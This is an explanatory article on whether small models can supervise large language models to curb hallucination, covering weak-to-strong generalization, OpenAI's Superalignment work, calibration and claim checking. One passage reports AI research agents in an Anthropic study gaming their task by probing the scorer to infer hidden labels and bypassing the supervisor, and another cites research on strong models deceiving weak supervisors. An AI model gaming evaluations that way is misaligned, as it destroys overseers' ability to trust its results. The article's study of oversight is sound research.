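# Can small models supervise large language models to reduce hallucination?

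## Hallucination, superalignment and the idea of small supervisors

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their wrong answers usually sound as fluent and confident as their right ones. A "hallucination" is a statement that a model presents as true but that is false or not supported by the source the model was given.

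One proposed remedy is to have a smaller, less capable model oversee the large one. This small supervisor might label the large model's training data, check its answers or correct them, even though it usually knows less. The idea comes from research on superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what less capable supervisors intend.

### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucinations are either factual errors, which conflict with the world, or unfaithful statements, which conflict with a source the user supplied or go beyond it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives an example of each. In the first, a model answers "Jeddah" when asked for the capital of Saudi Arabia, which is Riyadh. In the second, a user supplies a sentence saying that plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems, and asks what the harms of plastic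 pollution are. The model replies that it disrupts recycling efforts in cities, which may be true but is not supported by the sentence.

So an unfaithful statement can be true. In another example from Alansari and Luqman, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date missing from the reference text. A checker, meaning a model that decides whether a given source supports a claim, should flag the date, even though a biography of Jane Austen might support it. The survey also counts some other failures as unfaithful, such as writing a whole paragraph when the user asked for one sentence. That is a fault, but not a false or unsupported statement, so a supervisor looking for hallucinations in the narrower sense would have no reason to catch it.

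### Three situations behind a wrong answer

Knowing that an answer is wrong does not tell anyone why the model gave it, and the remedy depends on the why.

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer even though it has the right one. For example, a chatbot might answer "Riyadh" when asked for the capital of Saudi Arabia, but agree with the next user, who insists that it is Jeddah. The model already has the knowledge, so training only has to get the model to use it. A supervisor without this knowledge might conceivably help, if it can reward the model's general habit of giving its best answer.

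In other cases the model does not have the answer and guesses in the same confident tone. Supervision cannot elicit a fact the model lacks, so the model should either get it from another source, such as a search engine, or decline to answer. A supervisor that also lacks the fact cannot supply it, but might still teach the large model to decline.

A model can also misread a document that the user provided and that contains the answer. The supervisor can look at the same document, so it needs to read well but needs hardly any knowledge of the world. This is probably the easiest of the three situations for a small model, and we could infer little about the other two from a good result here.

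Honesty, or saying what one believes, differs from truthfulness, or saying what is true. A language model's "belief" here is roughly the answer it gives consistently when nobody pushes it towards another. The chatbot that gave in about Jeddah was dishonest in this sense. A model that learned the wrong capital from bad training text and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Guesses are harder to classify because the model has no settled belief to report, but they are dishonest mostly in their confident tone. Training for honesty could therefore address both giving in to pressure and the confident tone of guesses, but it would not correct mistaken beliefs.

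### The training terms

Developers build a language model in stages, and a supervisor can enter at more than one of them.

In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to better predict each next fragment. Most of a model's knowledge about the world comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want, such as questions paired with good answers. These target answers are the labels. When a small supervisor produces them, researchers call them weak labels because some may be wrong.

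Reinforcement learning trains a model without target answers. The model produces its own outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of turning a raw model into an assistant, the reward comes from people's judgments of which answers are better. The model learns whatever raises the reward, even if the resulting behaviour is unwanted. If a lucky guess is rewarded and "I don't know" is not, training favours guessing, which is a leading explanation of why models guess.

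Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A model that declines every question never hallucinates, but nobody would want it. To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. Sensible abstention therefore depends on calibration, which is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence in each, about eighty of them are right.

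### How often current models hallucinate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is one of the more informative measures. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. The questions call for short, exact answers that only an expert would be likely to know. Models get no documents or search tools, and the instructions warn them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A separate model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

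If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in each of those groups, accuracy is *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*). It measures how often the model answers wrongly, instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer, on the questions it does not get right. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of the model's statements are false. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly gives the share of all questions it answers wrongly. The benchmark also has a net score, 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts abstentions as zero.

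In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and warned that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The table gives version 1.1 results for two Google models (Gemini) and two Anthropic models (Claude). The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The figures for Gemini and Opus come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Fable come from the benchmark's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Entries with "about" are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published figures using the formulas above.

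| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (max) has the same 50% rate as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the benchmark, but when it fails to answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. It still makes fewer errors overall than Opus 5.5 because it answers more questions correctly. Argon is almost never wrong, but it leaves about half the questions without a full answer.

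Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and Argon 50%. Their net scores were almost equal, at 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon.

Among models with public parameters, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises clearly with size, and in June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) still described that relationship as strong. However, Jackson and colleagues did not find a consistently lower hallucination rate in larger models. When they launched the benchmark in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy of any model, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's small and cheap line, had an accuracy of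 only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%.

More recent results follow the same pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 on the original questions (67.2% against 65.4%) but also hallucinated at a higher rate (72.6% against 63.6%), because it attempted more of them. On version 1.1, LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis page, at 8%. Its name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can't know very much, so it presumably achieves this rate by declining to answer most of the time. The rate also varies within a single model. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at the medium reasoning setting and 11% at the high one.

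This suggests that the rate depends more on training and settings than on model size. Knowledge, however, has improved a great deal. The best net score at launch was 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36. By June 2026 the best score on the same benchmark was 40, and Artificial Analysis attributed the latest gain mainly to higher accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for the small-supervisor proposal. Large models have at least as much knowledge as small ones, but many of them are bad at declining to answer when they should, and a small model could in principle be good at that.

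Artificial Analysis chose questions that would be hard for leading models, so these rates do not carry over to everyday use. The models also answer without any source document, so the benchmark measures only factual errors. The company tests for unfaithful statements elsewhere, for instance in a benchmark of legal work where a task earns no credit if a check against the source documents finds a single material hallucination.

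### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Superalignment became a research programme in July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team under that name. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement of the team's first paper, explains the reasoning behind the programme. The company thought that AI vastly smarter than people could arrive within ten years. Its main alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works only as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. A future model might write millions of lines of unfamiliar and possibly dangerous code that even expert programmers would struggle to judge. Humans would be "weak supervisors" relative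 to such a model.

Nobody could run that experiment in 2023, because there was no superhuman model to supervise. The team instead scaled down both sides, using a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. In the December 2023 paper, a model at the level of GPT-2, released in 2019, supervised GPT-4, which ended up performing much better than its supervisor. This setup is practical because researchers already know the right answers to the test questions, so they can measure how much the weak supervision achieved. They might have no answer key for a superhuman system.

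OpenAI acknowledged limits to the comparison, including that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's large models imitate the errors of small ones. If so, the experiments understate how hard the problem is. The company released its code and offered $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman systems.

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. One said OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year and then most of it at once. Researchers elsewhere took up the team's experimental set-up.

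### From an analogy to a working tool

In the 2023 experiments, the small model only labelled training data. Proposals to reduce hallucination give small models several other jobs, which require different abilities.

A small supervisor can label training data for a large model before the large model is put into use. The large model learns from these weak labels and then runs without the supervisor, so supervision adds no computation during use. However, any error it learns from the labels stays in its parameters until further training removes it.

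A small supervisor can instead check finished answers and pass or flag each one, with or without a source to compare them against. AA-Omniscience used a similar method to mark its answers. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the company's lighter range, because it agreed with human graders better than the alternatives they tried, including GPT-5. However, it was given the correct answer each time, which made its task far easier than deciding from memory whether an expert-level claim is true. Developers can also use the checker's verdicts as a reward in training.

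Correcting and steering go a step further, with the small model rewriting the large model's answer or shifting its word choice during generation. The small model must therefore supply a replacement for the error, or at least a direction in which to steer the large model. A proposal by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former minister of digital affairs, takes this approach.

Finally, a small model can judge arguments from strong models. One or more strong models argue for an answer, another may argue against it, and the small model decides whether the answer is right. The strong models then supply most of the knowledge, and the judge has to distinguish sound arguments from those that are only persuasive.

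OpenAI's Superalignment team used the small model differently, as an analogy for a human being. Their experiment would have made no sense as a way of improving GPT-4, since the researchers had the correct labels and deliberately withheld them to study the supervisor's ignorance. In the hallucination proposal, the small model is a tool meant to make the large model's answers more reliable in actual use.

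The two purposes call for different tests. A small supervisor works as an analogy if we learn something from it about people supervising machines that surpass them, even if it would be useless in a product. To be worth using as a tool, it has to beat the other things a developer could do for the same money, such as giving the large model a search engine, paying people for better labels or having a second large model do the checking. People cannot make themselves as capable as a superhuman system, so the supervisor in superalignment is always the weaker party. A developer who wants fewer hallucinations can usually pick a stronger supervisor, so a small one needs some other advantage, for example that it costs little enough to run on every answer, or that developers can train it for one narrow job.

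Evidence about superalignment does not automatically apply to hallucination, or the reverse. If a large model becomes more accurate than the weak labels it was trained on in a set of language tasks, that does not show that it hallucinates less. And a small checker may succeed at catching unsupported sentences in summaries because it has access to the source text, while human supervisors of a superhuman system could not count on having such a reference.

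## The view that large models already know the truth and weak labels bring it out

A large model trained on a small model's labels could learn to copy the small model, including its mistakes, because training rewards this. It could also infer from the labels what task the supervisor intends, and then do that task with its own greater ability. The paper behind OpenAI's 2023 announcement, by Collin Burns, Jan Leike and ten colleagues, gives a reason to hope for the second outcome. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal sense of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to bring out a skill the large model already has, which the paper calls eliciting it, rather than teach a new one.

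Suppose that a small supervisor marks ten thousand statements as true or false and gets a quarter of them wrong. The large model could match three quarters of the labels by judging whether each statement is true, or all of them by predicting the supervisor's labels. But it would have to learn the supervisor's habits from scratch, whereas distinguishing truth from falsehood has probably been useful to it since pretraining. If it learns to judge by truth first, it will correctly judge even statements that the supervisor got wrong, such as "Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia". The argument therefore depends on truth being easier for the large model to pick up than the supervisor's errors.

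This view also applies only to wrong answers that a model gives despite knowing the right one. It does not cover whether weak labels teach a model to guess or to abstain when the model does not know the answer.

### How the experiment works

For language tasks, the procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers split a dataset in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the true labels of one half. Its accuracy on separate test questions is the supervisor's score.
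2. The small model labels the other half. Its weak labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct. The researchers fine-tune the large model on these labels and keep the true ones from it.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, combines the three scores:

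PGR = (large model's score after weak labels − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the large model gets 75% right after training on weak labels, and the ceiling model gets 90% right, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

Even with a PGR of 1, a large model can make many errors. In this example it would still get 10% of questions wrong, as it does when trained on true labels. PGR also doesn't measure the size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 1 is a gain of two percentage points. Anyone who wants fewer false statements therefore needs to know the ceiling as well as the PGR.

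The supervisor in this experiment has also trained on true labels for the task it supervises, so the word "weak" understates how much it has learned about that task. A developer who had those labels could train the large model on them directly, and it would probably end up near the ceiling, since the two halves of the dataset are about the same size. A small supervisor is therefore useful against hallucination only if it offers something that its own training labels do not.

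### What OpenAI found in 2023

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The team tested them on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
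|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest models | A confidence term in the training objective, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | A chain of intermediate models, each labelling data for the next larger one |
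| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added 10 to 20 percentage points |

Large models beat their supervisors in almost every case, but the result was weakest on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and listed the difference between the language and reward-modelling results as an open question.

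The language tasks are also only loosely related to hallucination. They cover ethics, common sense, reading comprehension, sentiment and some science, and the researchers turned them all into yes-or-no problems. For a multiple-choice science question, the model received the question with one candidate answer and gave a probability that the answer was correct. The researchers had replaced the part of the model that writes text with one that chooses between two options, so it could neither invent a claim nor say "I don't know". The task closest to factual error was recognising correct answers to science questions. TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat human falsehoods, was not among the 22 datasets.

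In chess, the model did have to write an answer, the best next move. The PGR fell as the large model grew, and some large models trained on labels from much weaker supervisors played worse than the same models without fine-tuning. This is only one task, but it shows that training on weak labels can hide a large model's ability instead of bringing it out.

Another of the team's comparisons bears on whether elicitation needs a supervisor. On seven of the language tasks, the researchers put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt and did no fine-tuning. For the largest models, this was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. If the models already have the knowledge, a good prompt may bring out much of it. With weak labels, however, fine-tuning with the confidence term still generally beat a prompt with five examples.

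The team named two ways in which its set-up may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. Future models may imitate human errors more easily, and pretraining text probably contained questions much like the test questions, whereas superhuman knowledge might not appear in human writing at all. To investigate the second concern, the team used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise a newer vision model that had been pretrained without class labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the newer model scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels, and the ceiling was 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 42%.

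This problem matters little for hallucination. Most facts that we want a chatbot to state correctly are in its pretraining text, so the overlap makes the experiment more like the real task. The ease of imitation is still a concern, because today's large models may be better than those of 2023 at predicting a small model's mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment with public models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three larger models with 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the original language tasks. They asked how a large model that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that is right only 70% of the time. They attribute such gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model gets some questions right that the other gets wrong.

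If that is correct, the supervisor also passes on some knowledge from its own training on true labels, and the large model combines this with what it had already learned. This would strengthen the case for small supervisors that specialise, say in medicine, but it would weaken the claim that the truth was already in the large model.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data and training, a large model that fit its weak labels perfectly would copy its supervisor exactly, and the PGR would be zero. In practice training stops well before that point, but some copying still happens. OpenAI found that the two models often gave the same answer on a larger share of questions than the supervisor got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the large model agrees with it on 80%, the two must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%.

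The copying also gets worse during training. When the gap between the models was wide, accuracy on the reward task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as the large model overfit to the weak labels. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy was highest would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But finding that moment requires true labels, which a real weak supervisor would not have. Stopping when the large model agreed best with held-out weak labels gave a PGR 10 points lower than stopping at the highest true accuracy.

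The most encouraging finding for the elicitation view is that larger models agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller models did, although they trained on the same labels and had more capacity to memorise the errors. This fits the idea that a large model already knows the truth, while a small model's mistakes are hard for it to reproduce. But the result should hold only when the mistakes are hard to reproduce. If the supervisor's errors followed a simple pattern, such as marking every long answer as true, the large model could easily copy them.

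*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) investigates a worse possibility, that a strong model behaves well where its supervisor has knowledge and deceives it elsewhere.

### Rewarding confidence, and what it may do to calibration

To discourage copying, the team changed the training objective so that the large model could hold on to its own opinion. Let *p* be the probability that the large model gives to "yes", and *w* the probability in the weak label. Let *r* be the large model's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. The auxiliary confidence loss is

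*L* = (1 − *α*) · CE(*p*, *w*) + *α* · CE(*p*, *r*)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The weight *α* starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others. The rounding threshold adjusts so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which matches datasets where half the true answers are "yes".

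The formula is equivalent to training on a blended target, (1 − *α*) · *w* + *α* · *r*. Suppose the weak label gives a 30% chance that an answer is correct, while the large model gives 60%, which rounds to "yes", or 100%. Training on the weak label alone would pull the large model's estimate down towards 30%. With *α* at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so training pushes the estimate up from 60% instead.

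On many datasets, the loss brought the large model's accuracy close to its ceiling. It also made the large model agree less with the supervisor, mostly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. On other datasets, the loss helped little or did harm, for example where the two models were close in ability.

The loss could harm calibration, though. At an *α* of 0.75, every target lies either below 25% or above 75%. Even if both models assign an answer a probability of 50%, the large model's target is 12.5% or 87.5%. Training therefore pushes the model away from uncertainty, whether its predictions are right or wrong. OpenAI judged the method by accuracy, which depends only on which side of the threshold an answer falls. A model could therefore become more accurate while its confidence became less informative, and sensible abstention depends on that confidence. In practice, the effect may be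 weaker because a model cannot fit every target exactly, but a developer concerned about hallucination would have to measure it.

Even without the confidence loss, the large model may be poorly calibrated. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for yes-or-no tasks, the calibration errors of the large model and its supervisor can differ by at most √(1 − e^(−*d*)), where *d* measures how much their predictions disagree. If they never disagree, the large model has the same calibration error as its supervisor. But the large model has to disagree with its supervisor to outperform it, and the bound loosens quickly as disagreement grows. When *d* is 0.1, the bound allows a difference of about 0.31, on a scale that ends at 1.

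In their experiments, larger students (the models that learn from the weak labels) tended to have worse calibration. This is only a warning, because the models were small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was to pick the more harmless of two answers, which is not a factual task.

*Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) tested tasks closer to factual error. Its eight datasets included one for checking factual claims and one of science questions, and its models ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The students beat their supervisors on average but got some questions wrong that their supervisors got right. Zhou and colleagues attribute these errors to overconfidence. Accuracy fell when they had a trained student relabel the data and trained a new student on those labels. This suggests that relying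 on a large model's own answers can bring out knowledge, but that training on those answers again may only reinforce its mistakes.

The same study found that students did best when the researchers removed every incorrect weak label. Doing this again requires true labels, but a method might estimate which labels to drop. OpenAI had tried keeping only the labels in which the supervisor was most confident, but this helped only when the labels were very bad, around 60% accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a more elaborate filter, a small network that predicts from the supervisor's internal activity whether each label is correct. The student trains on the highest-scoring labels and can then supervise a still larger model.

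### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 study from Anthropic by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used AI to search for better methods. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, both from the public Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, which is similar to the reward modelling that had gone badly in 2023. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

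The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The AI researchers never had direct access to the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on that test. Some also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and ignored the supervisor altogether. On the coding task, some ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed single predictions and watched the score to work out the hidden labels. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

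Results on new tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code, which was still double the result of human tuning. Another top method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relies heavily on the student's untrained judgments, which were much poorer on code.

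One of the methods they describe, with a PGR of 0.78, shows how far the idea of elicitation can go. It treats the weak label as evidence from an unreliable witness:

1. Before any training, it asks the large model which of two answers is better, with several differently worded prompts and with the answers in both orders. It records how strongly the large model leans each way and how stable this is.
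2. It estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, using clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the two models agree.
3. It combines the large model's leaning with the weak label by Bayes' rule, which weighs each piece of evidence by its reliability.
4. It trains the large model on the resulting labels, uses the trained model to improve the estimates, and repeats the process.

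For example, suppose the large model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better than answer B, but the supervisor picks B. Suppose that on examples like this, the supervisor picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The combined probability for A is (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%. The weak label lowers the probability a little, but A is still favored. If the supervisor picked at random, the probability would stay at 80%.

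Anthropic tried this approach on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with its production training system. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (The company's summary calls the method it tried the most effective one, and the full study identifies that method as the one described here.) Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step, where the untrained model's leanings on production data were too weak to correct the labels. The method works by amplifying those leanings, so it needs some to start with. The researchers suspect their prompt was too simple, because it allowed only a one-word choice with no reasoning beforehand.

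All three tasks in the study were again choices between two options, so a PGR of 0.97 does not mean that a model stopped making things up.

### What theory adds

Theorists have tried to work out when a student should beat its teacher. Their results are for simplified networks, and some explain the effect without assuming that the student has hidden knowledge.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives pretraining the largest role. In its mathematical model, a student that starts from random parameters makes no progress on a hard task, even with true labels. A student that pretraining has placed close enough to the right solution moves closer, then stops improving. Its remaining error depends partly on the term 2*φ*²/*μ*², where *φ* bounds the supervisor's systematic bias and *μ* describes how strongly the true task pulls the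 student towards the solution. Halving that bias cuts this term to a quarter, but more training on the same labels doesn't reduce it.

They then tested 471 snapshots of two language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, taken at different points in pretraining. Models with about 1 billion parameters supplied the weak labels. Early snapshots did not beat their supervisors, but later ones did, and their accuracy then levelled off. In one of the tests, success correlated closely with how easily a linear classifier could read the right answer from the model's internal activity. This is probably the best direct support for the claim that weak labels bring out something learned in pretraining, though the tasks were judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

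Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, define elicitation more precisely. In their setup, pretraining roughly narrows down where the relevant feature lies in the student model but doesn't identify it. They prove that a weak supervisor's outputs are enough to find the feature, and that under certain conditions the student keeps its other skills. They confirmed this only on artificial data.

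Other explanations assume less about the student. A teacher's errors have a random part, which comes from the particular sample it was trained on, and a systematic part. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that, when the random part dominates, a suitable student can always improve faster with more data than its teacher does, because the student averages out the noise. A student can also reduce the systematic part, but only under narrower conditions.

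The gain can be large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that for one kind of simplified network and target, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. They also describe when the gain is smaller or disappears.

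*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity as its teacher. With a limited number of labelled examples, the student cannot copy the teacher exactly, and this failure may improve the student. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had already linked the student's gain to how much it disagrees with the teacher.

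These explanations matter because they show how a student could beat its teacher without already knowing the answers. However, they are of little use for factual errors. Averaging out noise works when many examples follow a common rule, as with sentiment or politeness, so that correct labels on some examples help to correct wrong labels on others. But no number of correct labels about other countries reveals the capital of Saudi Arabia. The habit of giving its best answer might carry over from one fact to the next, and the elicitation view would need weak labels to teach the large model that habit.

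### From accuracy to truthful writing

Not every desirable property passes from a weak supervisor to a strong student. Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested whether fairness, robustness and privacy carry over along with accuracy. When they trained both models with added terms that rewarded these properties, the student's fairness and its robustness to hostile or unfamiliar inputs improved, but its privacy did not. They did not test whether truthfulness transfers, and the privacy result is a reason not to assume that it does.

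In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) used a model with only 125 million parameters to supervise larger models that wrote answers. They trained the small model on human judgments of which of two chatbot answers was better, had it judge new pairs, and trained the larger models on its choices. A separate reward model scored the larger models' answers. A student with 13 billion parameters scored 6.91 with the small model's feedback and 6.69 with human feedback on the same pairs. A student with 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 with the small model's feedback and 4.52 with feedback from GPT-4, which was prompted but not specially trained for the task.

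Part of the student's gain seems to have little to do with good judgment by the tiny supervisor, so the gain may not show that such a supervisor is good enough. The small model agreed with the human choice on only about 61% of pairs. When Tao and Li trained a student only on the pairs where the small model disagreed with humans, the student's score still rose by 1.79 points, compared with 2.61 for the full set. They note that in 44% of these disagreements the small model's choice had the higher reward score, so the human labels were imperfect too. Their procedure also trains the student to write the chosen answers before it learns from comparisons, and this practice in answering like an assistant may help regardless of which answer the supervisor picks.

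A high reward score also doesn't mean that an answer is true. In one of their examples, a user asks why anyone would wear a life jacket for snorkelling if it stops people from going underwater. The small model preferred an answer saying that a life jacket is not supposed to do that, which is misleading at best, since a vest that keeps its wearer afloat makes diving difficult. In the answer that the human preferred, the chatbot describes what it has "found" about experienced snorkellers, implying first-hand experience it doesn't have. GPT-4, asked ten times which answer was better, chose each one five times. A supervisor can learn to reproduce preferences like these very well without learning anything about hallucination.

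None of the weak-to-strong experiments described here measured hallucination in free text. Most scored choices between given options. Tao and Li scored written answers and summaries, but for general quality.

The closest evidence comes from work that used better labels. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced questions that tend to make models repeat common human falsehoods. At the time, larger models usually did worse than smaller ones in the same family, though they also gave more informative answers. An evasive answer can count as true, so the best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

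*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a model on truthful answers to some of these questions raised its share of truthful answers on others from 39% to 74%. The training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, so the training must have changed how the model used what it already knew. The elicitation view predicts this result, which was measured on free-text answers. However, some of the gain may come from evasive answers, and the experiment used true labels rather than weak ones. Training on false answers lowered the share of truthful answers to 10%, so labels can also bring out falsehood.

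The kind of label matters as well as its accuracy. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) compares ordinary preference training, of the type Tao and Li used, with a version that also uses labels for whether answers are factual. The study did not use a weak supervisor. On a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 50% to 58.5% with the factual labels but fell to 47.2% with ordinary preferences. In written answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the hallucination rate was 30.2% after ordinary preference training and 9.2% after one version of the factual training, according to an AI judge whose ratings correlated well with those of humans.

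A small supervisor that has learned only which answers people like could make a large model more pleasant but less truthful. To test the elicitation view on hallucination directly, researchers would have to train a small model to label answers as true or false, fine-tune a large model on those labels, and then count the large model's false statements and abstentions separately.

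## The view that checking an answer is easier than producing it

A small model that judges statements from memory is limited by what it knows, but it needs to know less if it can check them against a document. To write about Jane Austen's life, a large model has to recall dates and events, choose among them and put them into sentences. A checker with a biography only has to decide whether the biography supports each date. This takes careful reading but little knowledge of Austen, so a small model might do it about as well as a large one.

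The argument relies on documents, rather than the checker, to supply the knowledge needed to check an answer. If the user supplied the document, the checker can catch statements that are unfaithful to it. If a search engine supplied it, the checker can also catch factual errors, provided the search finds the right page. In ordinary use the checker has no answer key like the one the AA-Omniscience grader had, so the errors it can catch depend largely on the documents it is given.

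### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Systems that check an answer claim by claim usually work like this, though some skip a step or two:

1. A model splits the answer into short claims that each assert one thing.
2. It rewrites any claim that makes no sense alone. "She completed it in 1797" becomes "Jane Austen completed *Pride and Prejudice* in 1797".
3. A search program finds passages that bear on each claim, unless the user has already supplied a document.
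4. The checker reads each claim next to a passage and outputs a score, often between 0 and 1. The claim passes if the score is above a threshold such as 0.5.
5. The system flags the failed claims for the reader, deletes them or has a model rewrite them.

Flagging and deleting need only a verdict. Rewriting also needs a correct replacement, which asks more of a small model.

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from a news interview. One speaker says that airlines will describe bad weather and labour problems as outside their control. The other agrees about the weather but not about labour. A model's summary says that some airlines consider both problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. One of the four claims in this sentence, that experts disagree about the weather, has no support. A checker that only looked for matching words would miss the error,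 because the interview mentions experts, weather and disagreement. To find it, a checker has to combine what the two speakers said.

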